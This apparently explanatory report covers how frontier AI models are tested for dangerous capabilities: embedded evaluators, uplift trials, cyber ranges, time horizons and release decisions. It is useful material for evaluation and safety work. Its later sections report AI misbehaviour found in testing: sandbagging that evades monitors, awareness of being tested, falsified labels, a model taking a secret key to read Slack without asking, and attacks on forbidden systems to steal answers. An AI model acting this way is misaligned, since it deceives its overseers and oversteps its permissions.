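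Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a team switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. If Apollo finds no record of this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how the lack of confirmation limits Apollo's conclusions.

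OpenAI says the programme supports its commitments under the White House accord of September 2026. That may be right, because the companies promised in the accord only to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to WFAE's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Altman's promise went much further. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of evaluators but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise.

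Redactions can matter a great deal even when an evaluator reaches its own conclusions. On November 5 METR published a separate review, begun before the embedded programme, which found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. The public version omits some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the omissions include an analysis of what might slow the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. That is a good reason to keep the details from rivals, but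 withholding them leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. By contrast, METR could state in its *Frontier Risk Report* that, apart from exceptions it marked, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

### Small teams, commercial ties and leaks

Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs as saying, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares its programme to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. The amount of material to review is also daunting. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, counts 80 incidents involving a loss of control at the company, according to ITPro.

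Small teams can still find serious faults. In three weeks, one METR employee discovered several new vulnerabilities in part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later did much the same at OpenAI, also in three weeks. But even six people can't show that everything they had no time to examine is sound. OpenAI's narrow assignments make the workload more manageable but leave more of the company unexamined.

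Commercial ties are a harder problem for Anthropic. On September 18, it named Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. They have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. Also on September 18, more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). One condition is that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the companies it assesses, which Accenture plainly fails to meet.

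Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Pooled funding would remove one reason for Accenture to please Anthropic, but the companies' joint business would remain another.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it refuses money from AI companies and their executives, and it raised commitments of about $71 million from others in the six months to August 2026. This addresses the concern about funding better than the concern about personal ties. Both companies also still choose who evaluates them.

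Developers worry most that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. The Indian Express reports that measures under discussion include having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Observers could make employees less willing to speak frankly, and a ban that covered whole organisations would further limit access to the few qualified evaluators.

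Anthropic and METR chose to separate people instead. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work, according to Clubic. METR (2026) also sorts information into six confidentiality levels, and most of its own staff cannot see information at the strictest level. METR now has teams examining both Anthropic and OpenAI. If one company made a leap in secret, METR might be among the first outsiders to know, but under these rules it could not tell the other company.

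### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI gave no details when it told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property.

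OpenAI gives a different account. It said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that its investigation had found a breach beyond what their public letter described. It also said it had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. OpenAI has not said publicly what the breach was, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right.

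Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. Six weeks later OpenAI signed METR up for the embedded programme, but with less access than Altman had promised. With a list of approved contacts, some employees at least know they can speak to evaluators without risking their jobs. Other employees have seen what happened to the company's main contact with METR and may prefer to say nothing to evaluators.

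## Building and running a dangerous-capability test

Once evaluators have access to a model, they need a test whose result bears on a real danger. A high score on a chemistry quiz, for example, shows little about whether the model would help anyone make a weapon. Evaluators therefore work backwards from the harm. They describe who might cause it, find the step that stops most of those people today, and write tasks that represent that step. They then set a human baseline, try to bring out the model's best performance, and score it.

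### From a threat to a task

A useful description of a threat covers the attacker's skills, resources and goal. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, describes two such threats from chemical and biological weapons. In the first, a person with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, wants to make a known weapon. In the second, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs wants to develop a new one. Without the model's help, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. For the second threat, evaluators therefore need to test whether the model can replace that specialist, not just whether it can troubleshoot a failed experiment.

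A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many strongly defended real-world systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a strongly defended target when given only a broad goal. Breaking into an old server through a well-known flaw would not meet this definition, however quickly the model did it.

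Evaluators next need to find the step that stops most attackers. Suppose a hypothetical plan has three independent steps, and novices succeed at them 90%, 80% and 2% of the time. About 1.4% of attempts then succeed overall. A model that raises the 90% step to 100% increases overall success only to 1.6%, while one that raises the 2% step to 20% increases it to about 14%. Evaluators who tested only the easy steps could therefore record a big improvement in the model and miss that the danger had hardly changed.

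Finding that step can require secret information about attackers and their methods, which gives government evaluators another advantage. Testing just one skill can also be a mistake. The AI Security Institute has found that a model's performance varies greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a model that scores low in one area may score high in another.

Evaluators can't ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they use a harmless task that needs the same skills, and domain experts help check that the skills match. If the threat is an inexperienced person, the prompts should be ones that such a person would write, because an expert's precise question might get an answer that a beginner wouldn't know how to ask for. The institute suggests taking these prompts from recorded conversations.

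Good tasks take a lot of work to build. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) estimate that they spent an average of 30 hours designing and building each of the eight tasks in *TasteVal*, a benchmark of AI research skill. They rejected problems with solutions online, since a model might have learned the answers in training. They also chose problems on which the best possible score was far above what an expert would reach, so that the test would still work for better models. People and AI systems then looked for ways to score well on each task without doing the work.

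### Question sets, hands-on tasks and human trials

The institute uses four main formats.

| Format | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Automated questions | Cheap enough to cover many topics | Unlike real use, and grading can go wrong |
| Agent tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps | Show what the model can do by itself, often with automatic scoring | Realistic, open-ended tasks are harder to build and score than narrow ones |
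| Expert red teaming, in which specialists probe the model | Specialists can follow up surprising answers | Labour-intensive, and specialists usually try each scenario only once |
| Uplift trials, which compare people with and without the model | Measure what people actually achieve | Slow, and impractical for every danger |

Evaluators can score multiple-choice questions automatically, but open-ended questions reveal more about what a model knows. To mark open answers in bulk, the institute has experts write a grading guide, gives it to another language model, and calibrates that model's marks against scores from human experts. If the guide doesn't specify what a correct answer must contain, the automatic marks are of little use.

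In red teaming, the specialist can follow a fixed scenario and check whether the model helps with each known step of a crime. The specialist can also start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model gets. Fixed scenarios make it easier to compare models, but broad goals are more likely to uncover a route that the evaluators had not thought of.

The institute plans to reserve its slowest tests for models that look worrying in quick ones. This fails if a dangerous model scores low on the quick tests, and the institute considers it an open question how far quick tests can stand in for slow ones. It therefore makes sense to set a low bar for further testing, since an unnecessary trial only wastes money and time, while a danger missed in testing may not be discovered until after release.

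### Setting a human baseline

A model's score of 60% means little until evaluators know how people do on the same task. Depending on the threat, they may compare the model with experts or with beginners. Evaluators also have to decide how long people get, whether they can use the internet and how to keep them motivated. If bored volunteers give up early, the model will look better than it should.

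Jaffe and Sherburn took unusual care in setting a human baseline. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid them to read up on the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Matching this baseline is therefore harder than matching a typical expert.

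Evaluators must also choose which tools the comparison group can use. If people in that group have only a search engine, the test measures everything AI adds. If they can also use last year's models, it measures what the new model adds to those. A company deciding how much its own release would increase the danger needs the second comparison as well, though that comparison can make a steady rise in danger look like a series of small steps.

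### Bringing out the model's best performance

*Elicitation* is the effort to bring out a model's full ability. Evaluators can improve the prompts, adjust the model's settings, train it further on similar tasks, or remove its safeguards. They can also add *scaffolding*, which is software around the model that gives it tools, manages its files and lets it try again after an error. How far they should go depends on the threat, because a government's hackers would spend months on elicitation while a teenager might only type a question.

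The computing budget is easy to overlook. When the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on a simulated cyberattack in April 2026, the model's progress kept rising up to the limit of 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), according to The Decoder. A larger budget would probably have given a higher score. If evaluators plot scores against budget, readers can at least see whether scores have levelled off.

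Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. If evaluators adjust the prompts until the model passes a set of tasks, then report its score on those same tasks, the score partly reflects their adjustments. Evaluators usually avoid this by developing the prompts on one set of tasks and testing on another that the model has not seen.

Evaluators should read the transcripts for refusals and cheating before they trust a score. Two Anthropic models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, refused one of TasteVal's eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data and checked that leaving the task out for every model barely changed the results. They also had an AI auditor look for scores that models got by breaking the rules, such as by training on data reserved for checking progress. People confirmed each case before throwing out the score. A model may also recognise that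 it is being tested and deliberately underperform, which is harder to detect.

### Scoring the result

The institute aims to define in advance which results would count as crossing a capability threshold. Evaluators who choose the cutoff after the test will feel pressure to set it just above the new model's score.

A single score also doesn't show how much luck affected it. Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times on each task and calculated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of both tasks and runs. Most of the uncertainty came from the choice of tasks, because a model's results could differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. Running the same eight tasks a thousand times would have measured performance on those tasks very precisely, but it would have only slightly improved the estimate of a model's ability to do AI research in general.

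### Uplift trials in biology

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups that attempt the same harmless task. One group can use the model, and the other can use only existing tools such as internet search. Assignment is random because people who choose to use a model may already be more skilled or motivated. Ideally, graders don't know which group produced each result. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' success rates.

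Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each group has 40 people, and that 10 succeed without the model and 16 with it. The success rate rises from 25% to 40%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a decrease of about 5 percentage points to an increase of about 35. The model might have made no difference, or it might have more than doubled the success rate. The researchers would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, so an inconclusive result from a small trial offers little reassurance.

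Volunteers may be given the task of writing a plan or doing laboratory work. Written plans are quicker and cheaper to test, and they suit threats where planning is the obstacle. Laboratory trials need benches, supervisors and often weeks of work, but they can show whether the model helps when an experiment fails for a reason the volunteer can't describe well. Only a laboratory trial can properly test the objection that practical difficulties still stop most novices.

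The UK government reported a result of this kind in December 2025, based on two years of tests by the institute. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been out of their reach. The laboratory finding matters more because it concerns what people managed to do, not just how a model scored on a test. But the government's headline gives no group sizes, success rates or margin of error, so it supports the claim that uplift exists but doesn't show how large it is. The models are also a year old.

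Newer models have not always scored higher on biology tests. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026, as "High" for biological and chemical risk. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, an analysis in Mowshowitz's newsletter, reports that the model did slightly worse than before on the tests for that level and slightly better overall on the tests for the "Critical" level. The drop could be chance, but Mowshowitz worries that the model may have recognised the tests or deliberately done badly. A lower score from a model that is stronger in most other ways is a reason to read the transcripts before concluding that the danger has fallen.

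### Cyberattacks on simulated companies

The simplest hands-on cyber test is a *capture-the-flag* challenge, in which the model must find text hidden on a target computer. Scoring is automatic, because the model either finds the text or doesn't. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the institute's expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*.

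A real attack usually involves dozens of steps on many computers, and a model that is good at each step might still lose track of the overall attack. The institute tests for this with *cyber ranges*, which are simulated company networks. Its range called The Last Ones has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. By counting steps, the institute could see models getting closer to finishing before any of them did.

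The Last Ones was an easy target in some ways. It had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* explains. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

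So the institute built a harder range. Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, and the goal is to gain administrative control of its research network. The US security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its defences. Most importantly, the designers did not plant a way in and did not know of one (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026), so a model cannot assume that somebody left a weakness for it to find, as it can on an ordinary range.

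| Model | Reported in 2026 | Range | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | December | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | December | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

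*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) gives the May results. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) gives the run counts for Zero Energy. A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run stopped early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Given only the goal, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest evidence of a leap, because all three OpenAI models faced the same network. The table has no Zero Energy result for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so it doesn't show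 how far ahead of it the two Astra models were.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways:

- The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe what an ordinary customer could get them to do.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security team, human or AI, was watching or responding.
- A mistake in the network's setup gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended, though they had no login details.
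- One standard Windows security feature was off because it did not work well with the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

The network was also small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, without the cloud services that most organisations rely on. It had no real users and no old, neglected systems. Some of these differences may have made it harder to attack than a typical company's network. Neglected systems, for instance, are often the easiest way in.

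The setup mistake matters most for interpreting the result, because the test shows what the models can do once somebody is already partway inside the network and is weaker evidence of whether they could get in from outside. The institute plans to test the two separately, with one starting position inside the network and another outside it.

Other limits mean the results may understate what the models can do. The institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could all improve the results, and the institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

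*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private security company Irregular, had reached a more cautious conclusion in September. The model succeeded at all of Irregular's individual tasks in simulating network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws, but it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. It succeeded at only 52% of tasks that involved avoiding detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two evaluators used different targets and presumably different budgets, so their results don't contradict each other. Irregular's evasion score suggests that the lack of defenders on Zero Energy matters.

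The NCSC reached a similar view. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks without human help, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he said the results did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also expected models with downloadable weights to reach comparable ability during 2027. Safeguards on the original models will not prevent anyone from misusing the downloadable ones.

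Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had spent five months building Zero Energy and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Models solved it the first time the institute used it. Because both Astra models succeeded every time, the range can now separate them only by speed and cost, and a better model would score no higher. Models have reached the maximum score on other tests too. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. An evaluator who waits for models to beat the current range before building the next one may have nothing useful to run for months.

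### Measuring autonomy with the time horizon

METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete on its own, based on how long they take skilled humans. A model's 50% *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon might need only ten minutes for a task that takes a skilled human four hours.

To calculate the horizon, METR times people on many software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating its success to the human time. If *h* is the horizon and *t* is the human time for a task, the chance that the model succeeds is

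p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Because the formula uses logarithms, the model's chance of success depends on the ratio of the task's length to the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance is 50%. The number *b* determines how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer.

For example, a hypothetical model might have a horizon of 4 hours and a *b* of 0.6. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the bracket is −2, and multiplying by *b* gives −1.2. The chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time, which is about 2.3 doublings shorter than the horizon, or about 48 minutes. So a model with a "four-hour horizon" is fairly reliable only on tasks of less than an hour.

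Actual models have shown a similar gap. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) records METR's August 2025 figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which implies a *b* of about 0.56 in the formula. The 50% figure is still more relevant for most dangers because an attacker can often try again, but the 80% figure matters more when a single failure would expose the attempt.

The time-horizon method assumes that tasks get steadily harder for models with each doubling of the time a human needs. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose almost steadily elsewhere. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. Anyone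 judging a leap from a chart of horizons should check which part of the range it covers.

The bigger problem is that the tasks have become too easy. By September 2026, METR's tests no longer gave reliable measurements above 16 hours because the best models passed nearly all of the long tasks, according to *GPT-6 Astra è davvero AGI o non siamo ancora capaci di misurarla?* (Ballerano, 2026). The tasks can still separate weak models from strong ones, but they can't reliably show whether one leading model is far ahead of another, which is what a company facing a rival's leap would want to know. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR study from November, likewise found that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

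Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive to add. For a month-long task, METR would have to find at least one skilled person, and probably more, willing to spend a month on it.

Others doubt that the horizon reflects real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares it with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and argues that models complete much shorter tasks in practice. He finds that the 80%-success horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. His comparison is a good argument against using the horizon to forecast how much work AI will take over. It offers less reassurance about danger, because office work is full of unclear instructions and changing goals, whereas an attacker can pick a target with a clear test of success.

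### Automated AI research

A model can speed up AI research by writing code and running experiments, or by choosing better experiments. Most tests of AI research mix the two. Jaffe and Sherburn designed TasteVal to isolate skill at choosing experiments, which they call experimental taste.

The test splits the work between two agents. The model under test reads the problem, proposes an experiment and interprets the result. The second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs all the code, both for the models and for the human experts. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a specialised AI chip. The tasks include choosing training data, training language models and making them resist hostile prompts.

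The main measure is the *compute multiplier*. If the best human expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). GPT-4's was 0.03. Since December 2025 the best multiplier has doubled about every 3 months, compared with every 14 months before that. An Opus 5.5 attempt cost $282 on average, and an expert's cost $9,123.

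Jaffe and Sherburn found no acceleration when they ignored computing time and compared only the final results. Scores on this second measure have doubled about every 15 months throughout. The best models have become much faster at reaching a good result, but the results themselves have improved at the old pace. The added speed is still very valuable to a developer short of chips, because it lets the developer run the next experiment sooner.

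The models also had weaknesses that matter for research. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either. The models were worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored gains smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The researchers also hid the scoring method on four tasks to make them more like real research. The multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop could have been due to chance.

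TasteVal does not measure how well models choose which problem to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer by asking models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement between people. This suggests models have been much weaker at judging research ideas than at designing experiments, although Fable 5 is older than Opus 5.5.

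A company can also directly measure how much AI is speeding up its own research. Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold for automated AI research is met if AI doubles the rate of progress, which the policy calls a "dramatic acceleration", or if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

Anthropic explains this with an example. Suppose that in a normal year, training compute and the efficiency of training methods each grow threefold. Together, they have the effect of 9 times as much compute. Two such years have the effect of 9 × 9, or 81 times as much. Doubling the rate of progress therefore means an effective increase of about 81 times in one year, not 18. This is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity, because researchers may still have to wait for chips.

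The July 2026 version of the policy compares the new rate with the fastest rate that Anthropic has seen without much help from AI over at least three generations of models. This prevents one unusually good model from meeting the threshold. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend would lead to further acceleration. Doubling the rate just by buying more chips would not count.

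Anthropic may already have reached the threshold. In its November review of the company, METR estimated that the pace had doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and judged that AI probably caused most of the increase. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the review that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The best estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, so the data leave room for disagreement. With Anthropic's illustrative baseline of 9, METR's interval would correspond to a yearly scale-up of between about 17 and more than 700.

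The estimate also depends on which models evaluators can see. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models to the public ones raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate of progress. Someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its usual rate, but the internal models made that explanation much harder to defend. A competitor judging from outside whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold would not have had that data.

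## From test results to a release decision

Tests produce scores, but a capability threshold is a description in words. So somebody at the company has to judge whether the scores show that the model has a dangerous capability, show that it doesn't, or are inconclusive.

### Turning scores into a judgement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts with automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance the score that would suggest a model may have reached a threshold. If the model stays below those scores, the company can conclude that the capability is absent and stop testing. Otherwise it can order slower work, such as expert red teaming, laboratory studies or tests by third-party evaluators. It then weighs all the evidence, including how well each test was designed.

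Easy tests are better for ruling out a capability than for proving it. A model that can't answer questions about routine laboratory work is unlikely to guide a novice through making a pathogen, but a model that answers them all might still be little help in the lab. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges that passing such a test does not establish that a model has reached a threshold. As models improve, they pass more of the easy tests, so evaluators can rule out less. OpenAI has therefore treated some models as being over a threshold without direct evidence that they were. It accordingly described the GPT-5.6 models as ones it was "treating" as High in both cybersecurity and biology.

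OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical, in three areas. It reserves these levels for abilities that could contribute to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in making known weapons | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
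| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many strongly defended systems, or carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

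The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified good enough safeguards and security. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra is Critical in cybersecurity and High in the other two areas.

These descriptions leave a lot to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from 2025, points out that the High threshold for biology could mean helping 0.01% of novices or all of them. It also objects that OpenAI treats any test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, since someone may later get more out of it, when a release decision needs an upper bound. It suggests adding a safety buffer to the score, based on a conservative estimate of what better elicitation would add. With a hypothetical threshold of 60% and a buffer of 15 points, the company would act at a score of 45%.

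### How much a failed test proves

Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task 10 times and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 10 failures, this gives about 26%. For larger numbers, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

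| Failures in a row | Highest compatible success rate | Chance that an attacker with 100 tries succeeds at least once, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% |

So a model that failed 100 times in testing could still be almost certain to succeed eventually for an attacker who keeps trying. The true success rate may be far lower, or zero. But the calculation treats attempts as independent, and a real attacker can learn from each failure.

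Evaluators would need about 5,800 failures in a row to show that an attacker with 100 tries has less than a 5% chance of success. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on the AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range cost $168, so at that price 5,800 attempts at a single task would cost nearly $1 million. A smaller sample is easier to accept when each real attempt would be slow or risky for the attacker, as with growing a pathogen, than when trying again costs only a few dollars.

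A large sample doesn't help if the test is unrepresentative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test by Apollo Research in which the model had to label data for a simulated research project. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained what harm inaccurate labels would do, it falsified none in 20,000 runs, which puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 0.015%. But Apollo concluded that these low rates were not substantial evidence about whether Astra was aligned, because Astra so often recognised that it was being tested and Apollo had only three days to test it.

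### Five ways a result can mislead

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. One sign is a score that is still rising when the computing budget runs out. Another is an outside evaluator getting much better results from the same model. OpenAI found little progress in biology between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but Mowshowitz reports that Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. SecureBio found some improvements and some declines. When results conflict, the higher one usually deserves more weight, because an evaluator can easily fail to bring out an ability but can't bring out one that the model lacks. The exception is when the model cheated or had seen the answers, since either can inflate its score.

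Leaked answers have the opposite effect and raise a model's score. A model that has memorised them scores lower on new questions of the same difficulty, or gives right answers without showing how it reached them. The safest remedy is to write the test after training ends, as OpenAI did for two of its tests of Astra's behaviour. In one, the model met a barrier such as an "access denied" message. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Astra cannot have memorised that test, although its training could have included similar situations.

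The usual sign of evaluation awareness is written reasoning that mentions being tested. Apollo found this in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the rate was 50.6%.

OpenAI tried to get around the problem by replaying 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, with each model producing a new final turn using simulated tools. Its monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. The simulation was fairly convincing. When an AI judge was asked to pick the real version, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. But Astra's reasoning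 still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check is useful, but it can't exclude cases where a model suspected a test without writing it down.

A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A warning sign is a score far below what would be expected from the model's other abilities, especially if the transcripts contain strangely basic mistakes. Mowshowitz suspects sandbagging in GPT-6.2 Astra's biology results, partly because its answers to SecureBio and some of its work for the AI Security Institute also looked suspicious. The evidence is indirect, and chance or weak elicitation could explain some of it. But OpenAI has shown that GPT-6 Astra can underperform when told to, without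 being caught by monitors designed to detect this. If OpenAI can't find an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging, its framework says it should assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability.

Cheating can inflate a score, because a model that steals the answer looks as if it solved the problem. Evaluators can detect cheating by reading transcripts or by planting something for the model to steal. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a benchmark of attacks on software, and hid a second copy of the answer in a system the model had no permission to attack. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately. An automatic scorer that checked only for the right answer could have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

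### Who signs off

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews a report on what a model can do and, if the model is over a threshold, a second report on safeguards. The second report covers the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

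The group advises OpenAI's leadership, which can accept or reject its recommendations. The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the board, oversees the decisions. The 2025 critique casts doubt on whether the group, the committee or the board could stop a release that the leadership wanted. The framework does little to answer that doubt, since it lets the leadership overrule the group.

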